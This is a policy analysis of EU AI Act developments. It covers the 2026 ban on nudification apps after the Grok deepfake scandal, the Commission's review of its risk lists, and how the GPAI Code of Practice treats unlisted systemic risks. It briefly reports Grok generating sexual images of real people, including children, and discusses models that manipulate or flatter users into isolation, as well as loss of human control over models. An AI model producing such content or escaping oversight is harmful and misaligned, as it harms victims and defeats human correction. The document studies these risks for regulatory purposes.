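On disinformation, the Commission again pointed to existing law, including the EU's rules on labelling deepfakes and on political advertising. It promised to clarify in its guidelines whether some disinformation systems already fall under the election entry. A broad interpretation of that entry could bring them under the high-risk rules without an amendment.

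### How the ban on sexual deepfakes became law

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The AI Act did not expressly prohibit them until the 2026 amendment. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation did not apply, because the apps do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. The victim may never have used the app, for example when a schoolgirl's classmate uploads her photograph.

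The Digital Services Act did not fill the gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the law binds online platforms and search engines. The Commission could use it against the social network X for integrating the chatbot Grok, but not against a nudification app outside its scope.

The gap became a political issue in the winter of 2025–26, when Grok let users create sexual images of real people, including children. European Newsroom cites a CNN figure of at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January alone. On 15 January, MLex reported that 57 members of Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, had called for a ban under the AI Act. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act that month.

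The Commission was less certain about changing the AI Act. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said it was considering a ban. But Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* later reported that, in a written answer, she considered existing laws enough to ensure a degree of compliance.

Supporters of a ban could get one quickly through the Digital Omnibus, because the Commission's proposal was already before Parliament and the Council, which could add to it. France and Spain asked for a new prohibition in a Council document dated 11 February 2026, as Stieffatre reported in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI*.

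A month later, the Commission confirmed to members of Parliament that the Act did not ban such systems, even those producing child sexual abuse material (The Irish Times, *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law*, 2026). Two parliamentary committees backed the ban on 18 March (Eunews, *EU, apps that "strip" people are under scrutiny*, 2026), and the full Parliament then included it in its negotiating position (Slaughter and May, *AI Omnibus Update*, 2026).

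The provisional agreement of 7 May already included the ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), so the Commission's review of 20 May did not prompt that political decision. In the review, the Commission still called the Omnibus "under negotiation" and described the lack of a prohibition as a potential gap that needed further analysis.

The work behind the review may still have helped the case for a ban. *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on both the forthcoming review and the Commission's letter about deepfakes. The letter and the review reached the same legal conclusion, so the Commission may have drawn on one analysis for both. An official admission that the law had a gap would have strengthened the case, but France and Spain had already made their proposals by then. The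 final regulation refers to the duty to keep Article 5 under review, but gives the spread of these systems as the reason for the ban and does not cite the Commission's report.

The review procedure picked up the problem of sexual deepfakes early enough, but the Commission did not make a timely recommendation. The incident data, which ended in May 2025, already included such deepfakes, and respondents raised them in the consultation that closed in July. If the Commission had met its August deadline, it could have reported the gap several months before the Grok scandal and put a ban in its November proposal.

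The new prohibitions cover realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules by placing a system on the market for producing either kind of material. The provider of a general image generator can also break them if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) therefore suggests that a clause in the terms of use is unlikely to be enough by itself. People and organisations using a system break the rules only if they use it for the purpose of producing the prohibited material.

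The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcing it against websites run from outside the EU will be difficult.

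### Was it too early, or was the bar too high?

The Commission attributed the lack of other changes mostly to timing. When member states gave their views, the prohibitions had applied for only a few months, the authorities could not yet enforce them, and the duties for Annex III systems had not begun. There were also no guidelines on those systems, so officials often could not tell whether an existing entry already covered a proposed use, which is a good reason to hesitate before adding a new one.

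Timing is a weaker explanation for inaction on unlisted risks. Investigators can study whether a therapy chatbot harms people without first seeing how the Act works for recruitment software. The Commission writes that monitoring and revision apply even before particular rules take effect. It found the deepfake gap by comparing reported incidents with the text of Article 5, without any experience of enforcement.

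The other explanation is that the Commission's standard of evidence favoured the existing lists. To justify an addition to Annex III, it required "a demonstrable and comparable risk", and did not consider novelty or public concern sufficient. The legislature is responsible for part of that standard, because Article 7 requires a comparison with listed systems. But the Commission itself chose to treat silence in the consultation as approval, to exclude hypothetical incidents, and to count protections that nobody had tested. For example, it counted the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine as a possible remedy for the risks of chatbots, although that duty did not apply until August 2026.

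More experience with the Act may not correct this bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but makers of most unlisted systems will not, so regulators will learn most about the uses already in Annex III. The Commission seems aware of this problem, because it asked national authorities to pay particular attention to systems that fall within a listed area but match no listed use.

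A high bar has advantages, because adding a use imposes costs on every company that makes such a system, including those whose products do no harm. The Commission was equally cautious about removals and took nothing off either list. Waiting was defensible for debt collection, where the Commission had little evidence of harm. The case for waiting on chatbots was weaker, because the Commission had already recognised the risk and never explained how more evidence would overcome the lack of a suitable area.

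If timing was the main obstacle, the Commission should start adding uses once it has more experience. The Omnibus has delayed any test of this by postponing the Annex III duties to December 2027. It also gives member states until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, the supervised testing schemes that the Commission also hoped to learn from. Any review before 2028 can therefore draw on little of the practical experience that the Commission said it lacked.

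The Commission wrote that its next yearly assessment was due in 2026 and that it would publish the findings afterwards. It planned to gather evidence beforehand with national authorities, especially on the uses it had flagged. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their authorities when the deepfake ban took effect in December 2026, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

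## What must developers look for beyond the four risks named in the Code of Practice?

Signatories must follow the process in Measure 2.1 of the Code to look for any other systemic risk that their model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk found this way leads to further duties only if it meets the three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Signatories judge this themselves, which gives them a lot of freedom to conclude that they found no such risk.

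They must complete the search at least before placing a model on the market. It has four steps:

1. Compile a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic.
2. Analyse the nature and the sources of each one.
3. Decide, on the basis of that analysis, which of them are systemic.
4. Add the four specified systemic risks, whatever the outcome of the earlier steps.

### Compiling the list

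The five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 of the Code match the harms in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole. Almost any serious harm fits at least one of them. The appendix, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also gives examples:

- large accidents, and damage to infrastructure or other critical sectors
- harm to the public's mental health
- discrimination, and threats to privacy or free expression
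- harm to the environment or to non-human welfare
- threats to democracy or to economic security
- concentration of power
- content that is false, hateful, violent, illegal or likely to radicalise people, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent

Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their list. A developer must therefore consult them, but it is unclear whether each one needs its own entry. The safest approach is to enter them all and write down a reason for removing any of them, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request.

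A developer must also take certain information into account when it compiles the list:

- **General information,** such as research, forecasts and records of past incidents, that does not concern one particular model.
- **Information about the model and similar models,** including what the developer learns after release, serious incidents, and near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.
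- **Information from official bodies,** meaning the AI Office, the scientific panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

The last of these lets regulators draw attention to an unlisted risk without changing the Code. If the AI Office published a warning about models that give dangerous medical advice, every signatory would have to consider the warning when it next compiled its list of risks. A signatory could still decide that the risk was not systemic.

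The Code does not set a minimum effort for gathering general information. Measure 3.1 lists web searches, literature reviews, expert panels and surveys of vulnerable groups, and leaves the breadth and depth of the search to what is "appropriate" for the risk. The work could therefore range from a few hours of web searching to a year-long survey.

Under the Code's recitals, a lack of recorded injuries is a weak reason to leave a risk off the list. Signatories recognise the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data is too poor for a complete assessment, and agree that they should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research. The Commission applied a less demanding standard in its first review of the Act's own lists, when it excluded hypothetical incidents from closer analysis.

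### Deciding which risks are systemic

Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65) of the Act. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the Union market significantly, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. A risk that does not meet all three conditions is not systemic under the Act, however serious it is.

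The appendix adds six "contributing characteristics". A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the number of people the model reaches, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. The Code does not specify how many of these characteristics, if any, a risk must have.

The developer also has to work out where the risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources and allows for others. Some are capabilities, such as the ability to operate autonomously. Others are propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. The rest concern the model's circumstances, for example how many people use it or how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

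Analyzing the sources of a risk can decide whether it passes the filter. Suppose a model spreads false medical claims. If the harm comes from an advanced ability to tailor arguments to each patient, the risk may well be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the harm arises mainly because millions of people use the model, and an older model would make the same mistakes, the case for treating the risk as specific to those capabilities is much weaker.

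The Code provides no scoring system for the final decision and does not require anyone outside the company to approve it. Signatories do not make this decision for the four specified risks. A signatory that considers its model's hacking skills ordinary must still analyse cyber offence, although it may then conclude that the risk is acceptable.

### An illustration: concentration of power and public mental health

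A hypothetical developer is about to release one of the most advanced models and has put two of the Code's examples on its list. The assessments below are also hypothetical, and another developer could reasonably disagree with them.

| Condition | Concentration of power | Harm to public mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably met, because weaker models could not replace large numbers of skilled staff | Doubtful, because older models can also make users dependent on them |
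| Significant impact on the Union market | Plausible, but hard to show in advance | Probably met if very many people use the model |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Doubtful, because the power may stay with one company or government | Probably met, because apps built on the model can inherit its behaviour |

Power could become concentrated if a government used AI agents to do the work of officials who might refuse unlawful orders, or if a company automated its own AI research and outpaced every competitor. Several of the risk sources in Appendix 1.3 apply, including autonomous operation, long-term planning and the automation of AI research. A small group could cause the harm, and it would be hard to reverse.

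The developer could most easily rule out this risk under the third condition, because an unlawful order carried out inside one ministry does not obviously spread from the model into other companies' products. The developer could also argue that the risk does not stem from the model, because the power would come from ownership of data centres or from weak constitutional checks. A critic could reply that thousands of businesses build on a few leading models, and that their dependence gives the providers power across the whole value chain.

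In this example, the company that gains too much power could be the developer itself, which would then have to decide under the Code whether its own commercial success is a hazard. The Code requires an independent view of some matters, but not of this one.

Harm to mental health has almost the opposite profile. A chatbot that flatters its users and is always available might lead some of them to withdraw from other people. If companies build companion apps on the same model, the behaviour can reach users who have never heard of the developer. The case for counting this harm as a systemic risk is weakest on the first condition, because people became attached to companion apps that ran on much less capable models.

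The outcome depends on how the developer reads the word "specific". Under the significant-increase test that Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh favour, a risk is specific if the newest models make the harm much more likely or more severe. Long memory, a natural voice and greater skill at persuasion might do so. A developer would find it hard to drop the risk if it had good evidence that dependence rises with these abilities, but easy if it had never studied the question.

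The developer might also treat part of the problem as harmful manipulation, which it must assess anyway. But the Code describes harmful manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs that targets large populations or important decision-makers, so this would not cover cases where a model makes a user more isolated by being agreeable, without anyone pursuing a strategy.

### What happens to a risk that passes the filter

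If the developer decides that harm to mental health is a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to write scenarios in which the harm could occur. One might describe a teenager who talks for several hours a day to a companion app that agrees with everything they say, and who stops asking adults for help. The developer decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them.

The developer then has to analyse the risk. This includes gathering more information, testing the model, working out how the harm would unfold, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate may be a single word such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. The developer must also monitor the risk after release.

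Testing standards are as high for an unlisted risk as for the four specified ones. Tests must be at least state of the art, and independent external evaluators must also run tests. The developer can skip the external evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if an early search for qualified evaluators, such as a public call open for 20 business days, fails.

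The exception for developers that search for qualified testers and find none probably matters more for unlisted risks. Testing for cyber offence, a listed risk, is an established field. Testing whether a model fosters emotional dependence requires knowledge of both AI evaluation and mental health, and fewer people are likely to have both. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

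Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers are not limited to fixed questions and look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. This testing is meant to improve understanding of "the systemic risk", meaning one the developer has already identified, so Measure 3.2 does not require anyone to explore the model for unrelated hazards. A team exploring emotional dependence may still find a different problem, such as advice that encourages eating disorders, and the developer would have to take that into account when it next compiled its list.

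The developer must next decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave an example tier for cyber offence, which a model reaches if it can fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation at no greater cost than human experts.

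Developers must also define tiers for an unlisted risk, unless tiers are unsuitable for it, in which case they may define other criteria. For mental health, a developer might set a maximum share of heavy users who show signs of dependence in an independent study. Such a criterion makes sense because the harm may not increase with any capability that a benchmark can measure.

A developer that writes its own kind of criterion can choose one that its model will pass, and the AI Office will find it harder to compare companies. The developer also avoids a forecasting duty. Measure 1.1 requires estimates of when future models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, but only for risks that have tiers. The developer must still justify its criterion and include a safety margin.

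Once a risk has reached this stage, the consequences are the same whether or not the Code names it. Measure 4.2 allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. According to CSET, this process repeats until every identified risk is acceptable. In principle, a finding about emotional dependence could stop a release, as could a finding about biological weapons.

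This gives developers a reason to drop unlisted risks from consideration early. Dropping one requires a recorded explanation, while keeping it requires scenarios, tests, outside evaluators, monitoring and possibly a delayed launch. The extra work and possible delay could sway even a developer acting in good faith when it is a close call whether a risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities. Outsiders may not notice, since the public summaries that the Code requires in some cases need only describe the assessment's results at a high level.

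### How six named risks became four

The list of named risks shrank during drafting, but the duty to assess risks outside it became stronger. The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text in July.

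| Version | Named risks | Duty to consider other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may" identify further risks |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider other risks |
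| Third draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Signatories must select other reasonably foreseeable systemic risks that are specific to the model's high-impact capabilities |
| Final text | The same four | Signatories must compile a list, analyse each risk and identify those that are systemic |

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs asked readers which criteria should make a risk systemic and which risks should join the main list. They also asked how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The final Code mentions these only as examples to consider. Parliament and the Council later banned AI systems for producing them.

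The first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models. The second draft did not name it as a risk. Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* lists the five risks it did name. The third draft treats automated AI research as part of loss of control, and the final text still lists the autonomous creation or improvement of AI as one way humans could lose control. Developers must therefore consider it, but mainly as a possible cause of loss of control.

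The third draft removed discrimination from the named risks and put it among "other types of risks for potential consideration". The chairs explained that they had narrowed the main list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They described some of the excluded risks as serious but better addressed elsewhere, for example under the Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law or the Digital Services Act.

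Manipulation stayed on the list, but its definition became narrower. The first draft included large-scale misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", all of which can occur without anyone intending them. The final definition focuses on strategic distortion through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A developer worried about millions of people receiving the same bland or mistaken answers now has to treat this as an unlisted risk.

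The rules on selecting other risks, by contrast, became stricter. Under the first draft, adding risks to the six named ones was optional, though signatories had to do some exploratory testing for new ones. The third draft required signatories to select other foreseeable systemic risks, and the final text set out a procedure for doing so, with required information sources. Developers must follow that procedure even when they don't expect to find anything.

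The final text also gives more attention to social harms than the third draft did. It adds public mental health and concentration of power to the list of examples, and replaces "financial system stability" with the broader "economic security". The chairs also added capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights to the possible sources of systemic risk, and gave disregard for those rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values. None of these changes added a named risk, but they make it harder for a developer to claim that it never thought of such harms.

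The requirements for exploratory testing weakened over the same period. The first draft required "significant amounts of exploratory work" and obliged signatories to look for new risks, including through open-ended testing by qualified outsiders. The third draft kept a separate measure for exploratory work, including testing with civil society and other affected groups, but applied it only when necessary for an effective assessment. The final text makes open-ended testing part of the evaluation of each identified risk.

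This change deserves more attention than it has received, because exploration is one of the few ways to find a risk that nobody has yet described. Literature reviews and incident databases mostly reveal hazards that are already documented. The final Code requires developers to search more systematically through known risks, but does less to make them look for new ones.

### How wide is "specific to high-impact capabilities"?

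In their statement accompanying the final text, the chairs of the safety chapter ask the Commission to issue enforcement priorities making clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They also call the link to the most advanced models the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

Their reading would concentrate effort on a few companies and on the dangers those companies are best placed to assess. It would also avoid duplication. For example, a recruitment program that treats applicants unfairly will have to meet the high-risk rules for employment, and its provider usually knows more than the developer of the underlying model about how employers use it.

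Companies have an interest in a narrow reading because it gives them more legal certainty and more predictable costs. A company can budget for tests of cyberattacks and biological weapons much more easily than for a duty to investigate threats to "society as a whole".

Critics of the third draft thought that the chairs had sidelined fundamental rights. Signatories still had to select any risk to fundamental rights that was foreseeable, systemic and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the chairs had placed these risks under a heading about "potential consideration", while including the four named risks automatically. A developer under pressure could easily treat the risks under that heading as optional.

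In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), groups that had taken part in the drafting objected to this arrangement. They argued that risks to fundamental rights are linked to how developers train, set up and fine-tune their models, so developers are an appropriate party to address them. They also pointed out that the Act's definition expressly includes fundamental rights.

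The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the most advanced models amplify existing risks because so many applications depend on them, as well as through new capabilities. If one model ranks job applicants for hundreds of employers, the same bias can lead many of them to reject the same applicant. CDT also considered the draft an international outlier, because a recital of the Act mentions international approaches that recognise harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy.

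Parliament and the Council had agreed on a definition of systemic risk that included fundamental rights. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow that agreement through a code. It gave foreign interference, election manipulation and discrimination as examples of what could go wrong if the providers of the most influential models changed their policies.

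Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, warned in its comments on the first draft that extensive work on the listed categories could leave too few resources for risks with stronger recent evidence. It also doubted that testing a model in isolation could address harms that depend on how people use it. The first draft still named discrimination, so the warning about resources was not only about the later narrowing to four risks. Like other claims about the streetlight effect, it was a prediction, and Hugging Face did not measure how companies spent their money.

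The Act's wording supports the chairs on one important point, that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities even if its reach is wide. The definition mentions reach as a reason a risk may have a significant impact on the market, which is a separate requirement. The Code likewise makes reach a contributing characteristic. CDT's argument about scale therefore helps show that discrimination has a large impact and spreads across the value chain, but it does not show that discrimination is specific to advanced models.

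The recital that CDT relies on is useful evidence of what the legislature intended. If lawmakers mentioned discrimination and privacy when explaining systemic risk, an interpretation that always excludes both is probably wrong. But a recital cannot remove a condition from an article, so a developer still has to check whether a particular form of discrimination meets that condition.

The Code's list makes sense only if frontier models can worsen an existing danger enough for it to count as systemic. The Code describes three of its four risks in terms of a significant increase, for example in the harm an attacker can do or in a model's ability to persuade. The wording does not support the strictest version of the chairs' view, under which a whole category of risk must be unique to frontier models. That would exclude most of the Code's list, since less capable models can also help with cyberattacks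 and manipulation.

The same test should apply to risks to fundamental rights, such as surveillance. A government could already search messages for banned words with simple software, but an advanced model might let it analyze millions of conversations, detect hints and irony, and build a file on every person involved. If the model makes surveillance far more effective, the risk is specific to the model's capabilities in the same sense as the risk of a cyberattack. The condition concerns how the model is connected to the harm and does not rule out any kind of harm the Act lists.

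The argument that other laws already deal with some risks is weaker as a matter of interpretation. Article 7 expressly requires the Commission to take existing EU law into account when it considers adding a use to Annex III, but Article 3(65) contains no such requirement. Existing safeguards may affect how likely the harm is, or which measures would be proportionate, but they don't stop a risk from being systemic. The Commission's review of companion chatbots also showed that a list of apparently relevant laws can leave a large gap.

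Legal certainty is a clearer argument for a short list of named risks than for a narrow filter. A company knows roughly what "cyber offence" requires, but not how much worse a frontier model must make discrimination before the risk becomes specific to that model's capabilities. According to the letter to Virkkunen, a Code that interprets the Act too narrowly also creates uncertainty, because companies may later discover that the law required more.

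The Code cannot protect them from that. Its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation in the chapter, and the first and third drafts said that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance. The chairs' statement has even less legal weight, because it is not part of the Code. The chairs also asked the Commission to confirm their reading, which suggests that they did not think the text settled the matter.

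The Commission has since leaned the other way, at least in its public statements. When its enforcement powers began in August 2026, it included threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers must address. A signatory that relied on the chairs' statement to ignore fundamental rights altogether would therefore have a weak defence. Its defence would be much stronger if it had examined a particular risk and found good evidence that older models cause the same harm just as readily.

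## How can a new systemic risk be added to the Code of Practice?

Only a revision of the Code can add a fifth named risk, which every company that signs the new text would have to assess. The AI Office, the scientific panel and developers can draw attention to an unlisted risk without a revision, but a developer may still conclude that the risk is not systemic. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have started a revision, and no qualified alert from the panel has become public.

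### Revising the Code

Article 56 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the subjects that a code of practice for general-purpose models should cover. These include the type and nature of systemic risks and their sources, so naming risks is part of a code's purpose.

Article 56 also requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes where appropriate, particularly as technical standards emerge. Companies, governments and campaign groups can ask for a revision, but the article does not give any of them the right to force one.

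The Act does not specify who writes the new text. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, industry and academics may support the work. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the 2025 Code, and it could do so again or choose a simpler method.

Article 56 sets no standard of evidence for naming a risk. Under Article 7, the Commission must compare a new high-risk use with those already in Annex III, but the drafters of a code don't have to show that a new risk is as serious as the four already listed. The risk must still fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, which a code cannot change.

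Once a text is ready, the authorities assess whether it covers the Act's obligations. The Commission and the board of member state representatives confirmed that the present Code does, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. This step can be quick, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission issued a favourable opinion on a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, on 8 July 2026, four weeks after it came out on 10 June. Drafting the original safety chapter took nine months, so a lighter revision might take about half a year in total.

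The 2024 text of Article 56 also lets the Commission approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of member states votes on. Approval would give the code "general validity" within the EU, but the article does not specify what that would mean for companies that have not signed it.

Article 56 does not oblige existing signatories to accept a revised text. A company could refuse a fifth risk and try to keep following the 2025 version. That would help it show compliance only if the Commission still considered the old version adequate.

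In their statement accompanying the Code, printed by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter asked the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the Code. They proposed three elements:

- regular reviews, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other stakeholders
- emergency updates in "very rare and exceptional cases", which could take effect immediately
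- continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology develops

The chairs wanted a regular schedule so that companies could plan for changes. Two years from July 2025 is July 2027, so the lack of a revision by late 2026 fits their timetable. The drawback is that if a new hazard became apparent a month after a review, almost two years could pass before the next one began.

Emergency updates are meant for such cases, but they are difficult to reconcile with a voluntary code. For an update to take effect immediately, signatories would have to agree in advance to a text they had not seen. The chairs do not explain how they would obtain that agreement.

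A revision could also shorten the list of named risks, which fell from six to four during the original drafting. Companies that dislike a proposed addition can threaten to leave the Code, but Article 55 would still require them to assess the disputed risk if it is systemic.

### Guidance and warnings from the AI Office

The AI Office can act faster by giving signatories information about a risk, because Measure 2.1 requires them to take that information into account. It can publish the information or send it directly to a company. The Code prescribes no procedure or minimum evidence for either, so the AI Office could send a letter about a newly discovered risk within days.

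The AI Office can also influence how signatories classify a risk. The Code's recitals require signatories to interpret the Code in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. If there is doubt about the appendix on types of risk, they must interpret it in good faith, considering the legal definition of systemic risk and the probability and severity of the harm.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is an example of a risk that guidance could address. The AI Office might explain what evidence would show that dependence is specific to high-impact capabilities, which would remove the easiest reason for dropping it. The Office might go further and interpret harmful manipulation, one of the four named risks, to include models that isolate users through constant flattery. Every signatory would then have to assess the problem, almost as if the Code had named it as a fifth risk. But a company could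 reasonably object that the Code's definition of manipulation doesn't cover flattery without a strategy.

The AI Office's published work on the Code has mostly been about how companies should manage risks. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines who within a company should oversee, manage and check its handling of systemic risk. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers.

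At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office explained how developers can learn about risks by analysing how people use a released model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. This analysis could reveal an unlisted harm, although the meeting does not seem to have identified one. The Commission came closest to identifying one when it mentioned fundamental rights in its August 2026 enforcement notice.

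Guidance has limited force because a developer can consider a warning and then reject it. Still, the decision would be on record, and dismissing a specific warning from the regulator would be harder to defend than overlooking a journal article. Outsiders cannot judge how often this happens, because the AI Office may have sent warnings privately.

### A qualified alert from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can formally raise a concern even if neither the AI Office nor the developer has acted on it. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, it can issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission may respond by designating the model, which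 would make its provider subject to Article 55.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members of the panel decide to prepare an alert. They can do this at any time and on their own initiative.
2. A simple majority of all members approves it. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
3. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office with the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and its reasons.
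4. The AI Office processes the alert within two weeks. If it asks for more information, the two weeks run from the point at which the alert is complete.
5. The AI Office decides whether to use its powers, for example by demanding documents, evaluating the model or requiring the provider to restrict it. Otherwise it closes the alert.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which suits a risk that nobody has studied in depth. The requirement for a concrete risk from a particular model is more restrictive. Suppose pupils across Europe were gradually losing the ability to write because they relied on half a dozen chatbots. The harm could be serious, but the panel would find it hard to attribute it to any one model.

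The panel may also struggle to get evidence. The rapporteur (the member leading a task) can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company if a third of the members support the request. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the material. The other 57 members might then have to vote on an alert without seeing the most important evidence.

Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative may not be paid for it, because the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation does not require it to do so when it closes an alert.

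The Commission justified the majority requirement by pointing to the consequences an alert could have for the company concerned, and an alert can indeed lead to an investigation. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object. Using it for alerts could make a majority easier to reach.

For an unlisted risk, a public hearing may be more useful than an alert, because an alert concerns a single model and other developers may never hear of it. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders, and the conclusions must be public. Measure 2.1 covers public releases by the panel as well as by the AI Office, so every signatory would have to take those conclusions into account.

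The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no qualified alert. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the regulation's list of documents for publication does not include alerts. The panel is also very new. The Commission announced its members on 1 June 2026, and they first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

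At a special meeting on 9 October, the panel discussed incidents in which humans lost control of models, how well humans can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The Code already covers these subjects under loss of control. But its first draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk, and advice from the panel could strengthen the case for listing it separately again.

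### Updates by the developers themselves

Developers must review their risk assessments as their models and the evidence change. Measure 1.3 requires a developer to assess its Framework, the document describing how it handles systemic risk in general, at least every 12 months after a model's release. The developer must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. A serious incident or a near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved a similar model from another developer.

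The company then checks whether its procedures suit the systemic risks from its models, now and over the next 12 months. It must update the Framework without undue delay, explain the changes, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming them.

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report for a particular model if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The Code's examples include new capabilities, changes in how people use the model, serious incidents and better testing methods. The developer must also provide an update every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

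Each Model Report update requires a full risk assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. The developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but it must reconsider whether an unlisted risk has become systemic.

Incidents are a likely way for an unlisted risk to enter the process, because the Code's reporting duties extend well beyond the four listed risks. A signatory must send an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model's involvement led to a person's death. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health and for breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

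Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversations with a companion app. If the developer of the underlying model suspects with reasonable likelihood that the model contributed, it must report the death to the AI Office. It would also have to consider whether its Model Report still holds. Developers of similar models might need to update their Model Reports too, but the incident report is confidential, so they may have to learn about the case from the press.

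These duties are somewhat circular. A developer must update its Model Report when its reasons for accepting the *systemic* risks no longer hold. If it decided earlier that emotional dependence was not systemic, it could argue that the teenager's death does not affect those reasons. The best answer is that Measure 7.6 also covers developments suggesting that the assessment is "materially inaccurate". An assessment that wrongly left out a risk fits that description, although the developer first judges whether the omission was wrong.

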